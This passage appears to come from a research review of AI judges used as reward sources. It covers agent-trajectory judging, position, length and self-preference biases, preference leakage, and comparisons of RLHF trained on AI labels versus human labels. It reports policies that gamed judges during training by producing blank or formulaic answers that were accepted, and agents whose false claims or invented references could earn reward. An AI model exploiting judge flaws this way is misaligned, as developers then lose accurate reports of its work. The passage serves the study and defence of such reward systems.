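To see how much this depends on the model, the researchers looked for trajectories that at least four of five existing judging methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini there were 48, 30 of which were successes the judges had rejected. The most common cause was that the judges relied too much on the last screenshot and missed that the agent had completed the task earlier. With Qwen there were 78, 71 of which were failures the judges had accepted. Often the agent had done only part of the task or ignored a condition, such as a requirement to choose the *nearest* car park.

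However, how strict a model is depends on the set-up. With the simple prompt and 48 screenshots, GPT-5-mini had a recall of 95.1% and a precision of 88.3%, so most of its errors were failures that it accepted as successes. A developer therefore has to test the exact combination of model, prompt and screenshots that will supply the reward.

Which kind of judge is better also depends on its purpose. Wang, Gu and colleagues measured how well each judge reproduced the human ranking of 24 agents, counting each pairing of a model with a benchmark as one agent. Judges with higher accuracy ranked the agents more faithfully (rank correlation 0.89), but precision had no correlation with ranking quality (0.00). A strict judge can underrate every agent and still put them in the right order. In training, accepting a failure is probably more harmful than rejecting a success, and the researchers' own training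 experiment tentatively supports this.

### Why precision depends on the agent

Judged by precision, the best phone judge looks much better than the best web judge, with 87.6% against 69.8%. But precision depends on how often the agent succeeds as well as on the judge. If $s$ is the agent's success rate, $r$ the judge's recall and $f$ its false-positive rate, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{s\,r}{s\,r+(1-s)\,f}$$

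Take a judge with a recall of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 0.15, and let it assess 1,000 attempts by each of two agents:

| Agent's success rate | Good attempts accepted | Bad attempts accepted | Precision | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 170 | 120 | 59% | 85% |
| 60% | 510 | 60 | 89% | 85% |

The judge has the same error rates and accuracy in both rows, but the weaker agent fails more often, so the judge has more failures to accept by mistake.

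Different success rates largely explain the gap in precision between the two benchmarks. About 27% of the web attempts in the test set succeeded, compared with 53% of the phone attempts. The published figures imply that the best web judge marked 13% of failed attempts as successes, and the best phone judge 15%. The phone judge had higher recall, 96.3% against 83.1%. But if only 27% of the phone attempts had succeeded, and the judge's recall and false-positive rate had stayed the same, its precision would have been about 70%, the same as the web judge's.

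Success rates also differ widely within MobileJudgeBench. The Qwen agent succeeded in 13.7% of its attempts on one set of tasks, and the GPT-5-mini agent in 88.6% on another. If the best judge's error rates were the same for both, its precision would be 50% for the first agent and 98% for the second. In practice the judge's error rates may differ too, because a strong agent's failures are often closer to success and harder to spot.

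A judge's verdicts are therefore least trustworthy at the start of training, when the agent rarely succeeds. Lù and colleagues conclude that a precision below 70% severely limits the use of judges for training. That warning is fair for agents like theirs, but a developer with a stronger or weaker agent can't reuse the number. The judge's recall and false-positive rate are a better starting point, together with an estimate of how often the agent succeeds.

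### Tool calls and single steps

*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge on agents that read images sent by a simulated user and call tools in response. Three experts labelled the same 100 trajectories, with an average kappa of 0.782 between them. The judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, agreed with the majority of the experts on 86 trajectories, for a kappa of 0.709. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which would be expected on about 52 trajectories here because the experts passed 44 and the judge passed 34.

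This judge is strict, accepting 32 of the 44 good attempts and 2 of the 56 bad ones, for a recall of 73% and a precision of 94%. Its rubric may be part of the reason, since an attempt passes only if it completes the task, follows the instructions, uses the tools validly, causes no side effects and reports accurate information. Ma and colleagues also chose this model over two others partly because it had the lowest false-positive rate. With only 56 failures in the sample, its true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 12%.

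A verdict on each step would help with credit assignment. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges can give one. Their 305 computer tasks contain 2,814 subgoals that the agent must complete in order. For every step in an attempt, annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress towards it and whether the step completed it.

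The study's very high kappas compare people with people. An experienced reviewer labelled each attempt independently before seeing the annotator's labels, and kappa measures how well the two matched. For the judges, the researchers used Macro-F1. F1 combines precision and recall into one score that is high only if both are high, and Macro-F1 averages the scores for "yes" and "no", so that the rarer label counts as much as the common one. The judge in the table is GPT-5.6-Sol at its highest reasoning setting:

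| Question about the step | Kappa between people | Macro-F1, people | Macro-F1, judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which subgoal is the agent pursuing? | 0.987 | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 0.847 | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 0.869 | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 0.940 | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The judge was almost as good as people at recognising a completed subgoal but much worse at recognising progress. A developer could therefore reward an agent for each finished subgoal with some confidence, but not for each useful click. Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out that progress can be a matter of opinion, as when a step adds a new function to a program but also introduces a bug. This ambiguity can't explain the whole gap, because people agreed with each other about progress far more often than the judge agreed with them.

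The judge was too optimistic about feasibility. It marked the subgoal as infeasible in 5.1% of cases, compared with 15.3% for people. Reasoning made this worse, as the same model marked 9.7% of cases as infeasible with reasoning switched off. An agent trained on these verdicts could learn to keep trying when it should report that a task is impossible.

The judge was much cheaper than human annotation. It cost about $250 for the whole set, or 82 cents per task, while an annotator spent 5 to 20 hours on a task.

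### Fixed attempts and mistaken labels

The agents in these studies had not trained against the judges that assessed them, so a false-positive rate of 13% applies only before training starts. The rate can rise once the judge's verdict becomes the reward, because false claims like the web agent's report about the filter can then earn reward.

Using several judges offers limited protection because they can make the same mistake. In the phone study, at least four of the five judging methods marked each of 17 failed attempts as successful, both with GPT-5-mini and with Qwen. A majority vote among the methods would have accepted all 17 with either model.

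Human labels can also be wrong even when the annotators agree. Some of the phone tasks come from AndroidWorld, a benchmark whose programs inspect the device to check whether the agent succeeded. These programs agreed with the human labels on 94.6% of 205 attempts, so either the program or the people were wrong on about 11. The program may have rejected an unusual but valid solution, or the annotators may have missed that a setting hadn't changed. An agreement study treats the human label as correct in all 11 cases, so a judge's correct verdict counts as an error whenever the human label is wrong.

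## Controlled tests of bias in AI judges

In a controlled test of bias, researchers change one feature that should not affect the verdict, keep everything else the same and see whether the verdict changes. For the Lisbon trip, they could write two closing messages for the same finished booking, one plain and one cheerful. If the judge scores the cheerful version higher, the message must be the reason, because the flights and the hotel are identical.

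An AI judge can give different verdicts on the same prompt. Researchers therefore also repeat the unchanged prompt to measure how often the verdict reverses by chance, and count only reversals above that rate as evidence of bias.

Some features that might bias a judge are much easier to isolate than others. Researchers can swap the order of two outputs without changing their content, but making an answer longer or more polished can also make it better. Authorship is the hardest to isolate because a different author would have written a different answer.

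### Position

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges released between April 2024 and March 2026 by showing them the same pairs of MT-Bench answers in both orders. It measured position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of comparisons won by the answer shown first. The bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for the small Qwen 3 8B, and was 0.05 or below for 13 of the 21 judges. Newer models were not always less biased. GPT-5.4 had a bias of 0.083, compared with 0.045 for GPT-4o, although the researchers had switched off GPT-5.4's reasoning.

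This measure can miss reversals that cancel out. Suppose a judge changes its verdict on 20 of 100 pairs when the order changes. If it picks whichever output comes first in all 20, the first position wins 60% of all comparisons and the bias is 0.10. If it picks the first in ten pairs and the second in the other ten, the bias is zero, but 20 labels still depend on the order. Norman and colleagues therefore also report the *flip rate*, the share of pairs on which the verdict changes. The median judge had a flip rate of 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. They cite earlier studies with rates of 25% to 50%, so the problem has probably shrunk, though the test items differ.

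Repeating a prompt with the answers in the same order does not reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B had the largest bias, but its repeated verdicts were almost perfectly stable, with a reliability of 0.992.

A judge's position bias on one task does not reliably predict its bias on another. In a swap test on summaries reported in *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on 908 pairs when the order was reversed. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of those pairs and whichever came first in only one. GPT-4o-mini changed 329 verdicts and DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 142. On MT-Bench, however, Norman and colleagues had found small and nearly equal biases for Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.041) and GPT-4o-mini (0.047). One possible reason for the difference is that many of the summaries were about equally good. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey,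 describes position bias as strongest when the two outputs are close in quality, and *DIAL* (2026) notes that the bias varies with the judge, the task and the difficulty of the comparison.

The usual remedy for position bias is to judge every pair in both orders. Norman and colleagues cite a swap-based method that raised judges' consistency from roughly 60% to 85%. But for the 794 pairs in which Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second, combining the two verdicts gives a tie, which shows only that the pair should be left out.

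Scoring outputs one at a time avoids bias from the order of the outputs, but the order of the score options may still bias the judge. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests for this by rotating the score options in a rubric so that each score appears equally often in each position. For a five-point scale, a fully balanced set of orderings takes ten judgements per output.

### Length

Norman and colleagues found almost no preference for long answers in 21 AI judges, although earlier studies had found a strong one. In every judge, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011, so length accounted for at most about a hundredth of a percent of the variation in verdicts. This is surprisingly low, since a fuller answer is often both longer and better. The researchers warn that they used only one comparison prompt and one measure of length.

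*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports a large effect of answer length in even newer judges. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, each answered 620 questions from practising doctors and then ranked all eight answers to each question. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the ranking. In simulated patient consultations, the rise was 1.66 to 3 places, depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw.

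Neither study edited the answers, so neither isolates the effect of length. The medical judges also scored completeness, and longer answers may well have been more complete. Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues, as described by Ansari and colleagues, tested length bias more directly by pairing long medical answers with unrelated questions, and some judges still gave the answers high scores. It seems too early to treat length bias as solved, even if it has become weak on ordinary chat questions.

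Saito, Wachi and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human raters in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) and found that GPT-4 preferred longer answers more often than the raters did.

Developers can correct statistically for a judge's preference for longer answers, but they first have to decide how much of that preference is deserved. The tests by Xu and colleagues showed that such a correction can do harm when the better answers really are more elaborate.

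### Confident style and agreement with the user

Researchers test for a bias towards confidence by varying how assertive an answer sounds. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo did this with human raters in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023). The raters noticed fewer factual errors in assertive answers than there were. Such raters would also reward an LLM travel agent for stating firmly that a hotel is central when it isn't.

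Chen, Chen and colleagues tested human and LLM judges in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024) by altering answers in ways such as adding invented references or decorative formatting. Both kinds of judge changed their verdicts, to differing degrees. The invented references are especially relevant to agents, whose reports often cite pages that a hurried judge won't open. A judge can check such citations against the agent's tool results, but has to trust them if it sees only the final message.

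A judge shows *sycophancy* when it rewards an answer for matching the user's stated view. Researchers can test for this by keeping two answers the same and changing only the opinion the user expresses. For example, if a user asks which of two airports is closer to the city and adds a guess, the guess shouldn't affect which answer the judge prefers.

The best-known evidence on whether judges favour answers that agree with the user comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). In existing human comparisons, raters were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's views. Given a correct answer and a well-written one that endorsed a user's misconception, both people and reward models sometimes chose the misconception. The reward model selected fewer sycophantic answers when its input explicitly asked for truthful ones. These results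 suggest that people can pass this bias on through their labels, but the study used models from 2023 and doesn't measure how strongly a current LLM judge favours agreement.

The wording of a question can bias a model's answer even when nobody has expressed an opinion. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes an experiment with logically equivalent questions about mathematical comparisons, in which words such as "more" or "less" made models favour the answer the word named. A developer may therefore get different labels by asking a judge "Which attempt is more careful?" than by asking which is less careful and reversing the result.

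### Preference for the judge's own outputs

Counting how often a judge picks its own answer can't show whether it is biased, because that answer may be the best one. In Ansari and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing answers. The eight judges as a group also ranked Claude Opus 5's answers first 69.3% of the time, so most of its preference for its own answers may have been deserved.

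Questions with known answers allow a better test of self-preference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) concludes that strong judges prefer their own answers mostly because those answers are correct. But when a judge's own answer is wrong, a strong judge is more likely than a weaker one to choose it anyway.

Even then, a judge that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the right solution, and would then sometimes choose a wrong answer whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two explanations by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, while keeping the opposing correct answer the same.

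On a general knowledge test, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62.0% of being better than the correct ones. It gave other models' wrong answers 42.7%, so only the 19.3-point difference can count as favouritism. Llama 3.1 8B showed almost none, giving 35.5% to its own wrong answers and 35.2% to those of other models. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control, which used other models' wrong answers. Results were consistent when the control included only answers with the same mistake as the judge's. Asking the judge to reason first didn't reliably help, and made the problem worse for some Qwen models. Most of the judges dated from 2024 or earlier.

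#### The same answer before different judges

Ansari and colleagues compared how different judges ranked the same answer. For each answer, they subtracted the rank its author gave it from the average rank the seven other judges gave it. An answer that its author ranked third and the others ranked fifth on average would score +2. The judges saw no names, and the order of the answers was random.

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. Four of them illustrate how much the result depends on the measure:

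| Judge | Share of competitors ranked below its own answer | Places higher than other judges ranked its answer | Points above other judges' scores (0–5 scale) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | +2.22 | −0.75 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | +0.73 | +0.64 |

GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers far higher than the other judges did, although it gave them lower scores because it scored harshly in general. Qwen 3.5 122B also ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, but it seldom put them near the top because they were among the weakest.

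The average gap of 1.22 places slightly overstates how far a judge raises its own answer. A judge that raises its own answer pushes the other seven down, which lowers the average rank those answers get from outside judges. If each judge raises its own answer by $d$ places, the measured gap is $d+d/7$, so a gap of 1.22 corresponds to a rise of about 1.07 places.

The effect Ansari and colleagues measured looks much larger than the one Roytburg and colleagues found, but the two studies test different things. A model that favors detailed sourcing will probably use it in its own answers and reward it in others. That would raise Ansari and colleagues' measure even if the judge didn't favor answers because they were its own. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced the gap slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the same questions, so the judges were probably responding to the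 answers rather than to the names. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also found that answer style and the judge's training data affect self-preference. The doctors' review of the medical answers was unfinished, so it isn't clear whether the models that wrote the answers or the outside judges ranked them more accurately.

In training, a model that favours its own outputs because they match its general preferences can do as much damage as one that favours them because they are its own. Either way, a developer who uses the model to judge its own outputs will reinforce its existing habits. Human raters normally haven't written either of the answers they compare, so they don't have this problem.

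#### Rubrics, unrelated judges and panels

Objective rubric criteria leave less room for taste, but some self-preference remains. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had judges check criteria that a program could verify, such as whether a text contains no commas or whether code passes a test. They measured how often a judge marked failed criteria as met. They divided this error rate for the judge's own outputs by its error rate for unrelated models' outputs, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

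On instructions such as avoiding commas, most ratios were slightly above 1, and few differed from 1 by more than chance could explain. On code, the ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but its few errors were heavily concentrated on its own programs. One possible reason is that a model that overlooks a special case when writing a program overlooks it again when checking the program.

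Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference when judges compared two outputs directly than when they checked criteria. Ansari and colleagues found almost the same gap with a rubric (1.22 places) as without one (1.26), possibly because their judges gave broad scores on qualities such as clinical usefulness and then ranked the answers at their own discretion. Narrow yes-or-no criteria leave less room for judgment. Pombal and colleagues also found more bias on subjective medical criteria, such as communication, than on accuracy.

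The simplest way to remove self-preference is to choose a judge unrelated to the policy, although that judge will have other biases. A panel of judges reduces the influence of each one's biases. When Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of five judges from different model families, self-preference fell but did not disappear, and accuracy stayed the same or rose. Including accurate judges mattered more than including many model families.

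Adding judges to a panel helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of faulty reward checks, reports that nine leading judges together are equivalent to about two independent votes because they tend to make the same mistakes. Under the standard formula for averaging correlated errors, this corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.44 between the errors of any two judges. A panel can outvote one judge that is biased toward its own answers, but not a bias that most of its members share, such as one toward long answers.

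### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model trained on its outputs. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned copies of a small "student" model on each set of answers. They then had the large models compare the students, to test whether a judge favoured its own student more than a different judge did.

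Their leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate under its related judge exceeds its average win rate under both judges. If GPT-4o's student wins 60% of comparisons under GPT-4o and 40% under Gemini, its average is 50% and its score is 20%, because 60 is 20% higher than 50. The researchers then average the scores of the two students in a pair.

With Mistral 7B as the student model, the leakage score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The measure only detects differences between judges, so the low score doesn't prove that GPT-4o and Llama were fair. If both are biased towards the same style, both would favour a student that has it.

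Leakage fell as the link between the two models became weaker:

| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
| --- | --- |
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge | 19.3–22.3% |
| Different models from the same series | 8.9% |
| Same company's models from different series | 2.8% |

The judges did not seem to recognise their students' answers, doing about as well as guessing when Li and colleagues asked them to identify them. A small classifier trained for this purpose told the three students apart with 82.4% accuracy, so the answers contained traces of their source. In a later version of the test, rewriting the answers to remove stylistic habits reduced the GPT-4o and Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%, while changing only the wording reduced it to 11.2%.

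All of these students imitated complete answers. Li and colleagues also tried a setup closer to AI feedback. The large models only labelled pairs of existing answers, and the students learned from the labels with DPO. The leakage score in this setup was 5.2%. Labels probably carry less of a model's style than its full answers, but this was one experiment with a fixed set of answers.

Leakage matters most when related models both label the training data and grade the result. Suppose a developer uses a model to choose between a travel-booking agent's trajectories, and the model tends to pick those with long closing summaries. Training on these choices makes such summaries more common. If the developer then grades the agent with the same model or a closely related one, the agent's score rises even if it books no better trips. An unrelated judge would be less likely to reward the longer summaries,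 and checking the bookings would show whether the agent had improved.

Instructions to the judge may not be enough to fix its bias toward related models. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4 on human-labelled pairs that included answers from models trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. GPT-4's errors favoured those models by 17.8 percentage points. The gap was 18.3 points with a changed prompt, 18.7 with paraphrased answers and 15.6 when GPT-4 was asked to reason first. The largest reduction, to 7.3 points, came from estimating the bias on a separate set of examples and adjusting the verdicts.

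### Empty and formulaic answers

Some AI judges accept responses that contain no answer, even when they have the correct answer for comparison. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave judges a question, the correct answer and a response, and asked whether the response matched the correct answer. Few human raters would accept the responses it used, which were blank, consisted of a punctuation mark, or only announced that a solution would follow.

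False-positive rates differed greatly between judges. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, OpenAI's o1 averaged 6.0% and GPT-4o 14.6%, while two openly available models did far worse, Qwen2.5-72B at 66.8% and Llama 3 70B at 80.6%. Claude 4 averaged 0.7% on one set of mixed factual questions. Neither larger size nor specialised training as a checker reliably protected a judge. One specially trained checker accepted blank answers to 66.8% of problems on a mathematics benchmark.

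An ordinary agreement study would probably miss this flaw, because normal models seldom give blank answers. Zhao and colleagues found it only when a policy in training started producing them.

Having the judge reason first or taking the majority of several verdicts didn't reliably help, and sometimes made the problem worse. Removing the question from the judge's prompt helped considerably. A judge that sees the question may solve it, find that its own solution matches the reference, and overlook that the response doesn't contain that answer. But some responses make sense only alongside the question, so removing it suits short factual answers better than an agent's report.

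Retraining the judge worked best. Zhao and colleagues took the first sentence of each of 20,000 model-written solutions, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. They then fine-tuned two models as judges on the combined data. Both judges accepted almost none of the worthless responses, including ones that had not appeared in training. The smaller judge still agreed closely with people on ordinary responses, with a kappa of 0.90, so it hadn't just learned to reject more answers.

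## Training experiments: AI labels against human labels

Labels from an AI judge with known biases could still produce as good a policy as human labels do, because human labels contain errors too. To find out, researchers have to train one policy on each kind of label and compare the two policies.

For the Lisbon trip, a developer could collect 10,000 pairs of attempts and have people and an AI judge each label every pair. She would then train two copies of the same starting model, one on each set of labels, with the same algorithm and amount of training. People who hadn't labeled any of the pairs would compare the two agents on new trips without knowing which was which.

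A comparison of AI and human labels should train both agents on the same pairs, because otherwise the better agent may simply have had better examples. The agents should also be graded by an AI judge or human raters who did not label those pairs, because an agent trained on the grader's own labels would have an advantage from learning the grader's preferences.

An experiment with equal numbers of AI and human labels compares their quality but doesn't account for their difference in price. If AI labels cost a tenth as much, the money for 10,000 human labels would buy 100,000 AI labels.

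### The closest match

Lee and colleagues came close to this design on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. The human labels came from published OpenAI and Anthropic datasets, with about 92,000 comparisons of summaries and over 40,000 for each kind of dialogue. PaLM 2 L, a large Google model, labelled the same pairs. The researchers trained a reward model on each set of labels and a policy against each reward model, using the much smaller PaLM 2 XS for both. Human evaluators then ranked the policies' answers, with three people rating each item.

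| Comparison, judged by people | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-labelled policy preferred to SFT | 71% | 63% |
| Human-labelled policy preferred to SFT | 73% | 64% |
| AI-labelled policy preferred to human-labelled policy | 50% | 52% |

None of the differences between AI and human labels in this table was statistically significant, but small differences may still exist. Elsewhere in the same paper, a gap between win rates of 68% and 74% was significant and one between 71% and 74% wasn't. The evaluation could apparently detect a difference of about six percentage points but might have missed one of two or three.

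In the harmless dialogue task, evaluators marked each answer as harmful or harmless. They rated 88% of answers from the policy trained on AI labels as harmless, compared with 76% for the policy trained on human labels and 64% for SFT. The lead of the policy trained on AI labels was significant. This measure ignores usefulness, so a policy that refused every request would probably score close to 100%.

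Both trained policies wrote longer summaries (164 characters with AI labels and 161 with human labels) than the SFT model (132). When Lee and colleagues estimated how evaluators would have chosen between summaries of equal length, the win rates over SFT fell to 59% for AI labels and 61% for human labels. Length therefore explains more than half of the lead over SFT but hardly affects the comparison between AI and human labels. On a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither kind of label meaningfully improved on SFT after the same correction.

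The experiment departed from the ideal design in two ways. First, for summaries, the reward model for AI labels started from the SFT model, while the one for human labels started from plain PaLM 2 XS. Each was most accurate with that starting point, though the choice changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points. The second departure is harder to dismiss, because an LLM helped select the final version of each policy by comparing its answers with the SFT model's, which may have favoured versions that appeal to an AI judge. However, people made the final comparisons, so such versions would have gained an advantage only if people liked them too.

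#### Less accurate reward models, equally good policies

The reward models trained on AI labels were worse at predicting which output people had chosen in held-out pairs:

| Task | Accuracy with AI labels | Accuracy with human labels | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries | 74.2% | 79.3% | 5.1 |
| Helpful dialogue | 67.8% | 76.0% | 8.2 |
| Harmless dialogue | 69.7% | 72.1% | 2.4 |

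Yet the policies trained with the AI-labelled reward models did as well or better. Part of the accuracy gap is unsurprising, because the human-labelled reward models learned from the same raters whose choices they had to predict. They could learn those raters' quirks, which the policies' evaluators may not have shared.

In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues trained two summarising policies on AI labels, changing only the judge's prompt. The better prompt raised the judge's agreement with human labels from 76.1% to 78.0%, and people preferred the resulting summaries to the other policy's 59% of the time. But the reward model trained on these labels predicted human choices less accurately (74.2% against 77.9%). Two policies are too few to establish a general rule, but the result is a good reason not to choose between label sources by reward-model accuracy alone.

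#### Mixing the two kinds of label

Training one reward model on both human and AI labels didn't help. The resulting policy beat SFT on summaries 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, and the difference wasn't significant. The AI judge labelled the same dataset that people had already labelled, so it added no new examples. Lee and colleagues suggest that it might work better to collect far more AI labels than human ones, or to train on AI labels first and then collect human labels on the improved policy's outputs.

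These results come from PaLM 2 models and from tasks that a person can assess by reading a post and a two-line summary. For medicine, law and employment, Lee and colleagues say that human experts trained to apply strict policies should remain the gold standard for labeling.

### Imitating the judge instead

A model that can judge answers can usually also write them. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) asked whether a developer gains more from training on a strong model's preferences or on its answers.

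The experiments used strong models in three roles. A *teacher* wrote answers for the policy to imitate, a *critic* labelled preference pairs, and an *evaluator* graded the finished policies. The prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations in which GPT-3.5 wrote the standard answers. In the AI-feedback version, the policy was trained to imitate the teacher on 10% of the prompts, then trained with DPO on the critic's labels for the other 90%. In the imitation version, it was trained to imitate the teacher on all the prompts. For 805 instructions, the evaluator compared each policy's answers with those of an older GPT-3 model.

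With GPT-3.5 as the teacher and GPT-4 as the critic, AI feedback raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points over imitation alone for nearly every starting model. But in this comparison, only the AI-feedback version had access to GPT-4. When the policy imitated GPT-4's answers instead, with no preference training, it matched or beat the AI-feedback version for every starting model. When GPT-4 served as both teacher and critic, the preference stage added little or nothing. Using Claude in place of GPT-4 led to the same conclusion.

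Part of the apparent benefit of AI feedback therefore came from a weak teacher. A small simulation in the paper illustrates one possible reason. It ranks 100 possible answers by quality, with the teacher's answers clustered around the 80th percentile and the untrained student's around the 40th. Imitating 500,000 of the teacher's answers produces a better student than training on preferences between 500,000 pairs of the student's own answers. The preferences correctly favour the better answer in each pair, but hardly any of the answers are as good as the teacher's. Similarly, a judge can't teach a travel agent to book old-town hotels if none of the attempts it compares includes one.

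The starting model also affected the win rate more than the source of the AI-labelled pairs did. Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 71.1% when trained on pairs containing its own answers and 68.5% on pairs containing Llama 7B's answers. Llama 7B reached only 45.0% with its own answers and 47.6% with Mistral's.

#### The same model as critic and evaluator

GPT-4 graded the policies trained on its own preferences, using the same prompt it had used to label the pairs. Sharma and colleagues chose this setup because they thought it should help those policies, and they were surprised that imitation still did as well.

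The comparison may instead have favoured the policy that imitated GPT-4, since such a policy picks up GPT-4's style as well as its knowledge, and GPT-4 may reward that style. In the preference-leakage experiments by Li and colleagues, judges favoured related student models much more when the students had imitated complete answers than when they had learned only from preference labels. Those experiments used other models and answers, so they don't show how large the effect was here. A human evaluation could have shown whether people also preferred the imitators.

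#### Why the result may not hold for human feedback

Sharma and colleagues warn against concluding that imitation could also replace human preferences. Earlier work had repeatedly found that RLHF improves on imitation of human answers. They suggest that people hired to write thousands of answers may lack the time, knowledge or incentive to write excellent ones, but can still recognise and prefer a detailed answer. Training on their preferences can therefore produce a policy that writes better answers than they did. A language model, by contrast, may need more tokens to compare two answers than to write a new one, because the comparison prompt has to contain both answers.

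The finding also applies only when a better model is available to imitate. A developer whose policy is already the strongest model has none, although a judge may still help by picking out the policy's best attempts.

The experiment included no human labels, so it doesn't contradict the near-tie that Lee and colleagues found. Both of their policies started from the same SFT model, and both could have started from a stronger one. But the experiment does make their 71% win rate over SFT less impressive. Their SFT model learned to summarise from the human-written summaries in the Reddit dataset, and training it to imitate PaLM 2 L's summaries might have achieved some of the same improvement.

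### Weak judges as teachers

Lee and colleagues also replaced the large judge, PaLM 2 L, with PaLM 2 XS, a model the same size as the policy. PaLM 2 XS agreed with human labels on summaries 62.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for PaLM 2 L. When the researchers reversed the order of the two summaries, it chose the same position again in 56% of pairs. People still preferred the policy trained on its labels to the SFT policy 68% of the time, nearly as often as they preferred the policy trained on PaLM 2 L's labels (71%).

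Averaging the judge's preferences over the two response orders may explain part of this. When the small judge chose by position alone, its two preferences largely cancelled out, leaving a label near 0.5 that gave the reward model little to learn from. The remaining labels were probably more than 62.7% accurate.

The same small judge produced an even better policy when it scored the policy's outputs directly during training, without a reward model. That policy beat SFT 74% of the time and beat the policy trained on the small judge's labels 60% of the time. In helpful dialogue, the judge was the same model the policy started from, and direct scoring still won 66% of comparisons with SFT. On these short tasks, how the researchers used the judge mattered at least as much as its size.

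Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, used a much smaller judge, OPT-125M, which has 125 million parameters. They first trained it on human preferences from part of Anthropic's dialogue dataset, then used it to label the remaining pairs. They trained larger policies on either its labels or the original human labels for those pairs, keeping the model and algorithm the same.

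The small judge, OPT-125M, chose the same answer as people on 60.6% of pairs, but policies trained on its labels scored as high as policies trained on human labels, or higher. The scores came from a separate reward model that the researchers treated as the standard of quality. When GPT-4 compared the two kinds of policy on 100 prompts, each won about half the time. OPT-125M's labels also produced a better policy than labels from GPT-4, which was prompted but not trained on human preferences.

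The judge's labels may work well despite often disagreeing with people's because, measured against the standard reward model, replacing human labels with them introduced only slightly more errors than it removed. On the pairs where the judge and people disagreed, the reward model agreed with the judge 44.3% of the time. Across the whole dataset, it agreed with people against the judge on about 22% of pairs and with the judge against people on about 17%. When GPT-4 judged the disputed pairs ten times each, its verdicts were less consistent than on the undisputed pairs (66% against 84%), so many of the disputes were probably close calls.

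A policy trained only on pairs where the judge disagreed with people scored 4.0 on the standard reward model, compared with about 2.2 for a model without any fine-tuning and 4.8 for a policy trained on all the judge's labels. This result needs more caution because every policy first learned to imitate the preferred answers in its data. Some of the improvement must therefore come from learning to answer like a chat assistant, which a model can learn even from the worse answer in each pair.

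The judge in this experiment mainly extends human feedback, because it learned what people preferred from human labels and applied that to new pairs. This can also average out individual raters' mistakes. It can still greatly reduce the amount of human labelling needed. When people had labelled only a sixteenth of the data, the policy did nearly as well as one trained on human labels. However, people never compared the finished policies, so the claim that weak AI labels can beat human ones rests on evaluations by a reward model and GPT-4.

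### Sending only some pairs to people

A developer who can afford only a few human labels has to choose which pairs people should label. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model to find the pairs that an AI judge probably mislabeled.

GPT-4o first labels every pair, and the researchers train a reward model on those labels. They then check how closely the reward model's scores match each label. For example, if GPT-4o usually prefers central hotels but once picked the airport hotel, the reward model will have learned the general pattern and will score the central hotel higher, so the method flags that label as suspicious. It automatically reverses the labels that conflict most strongly with the scores and sends the less clear ones to people.

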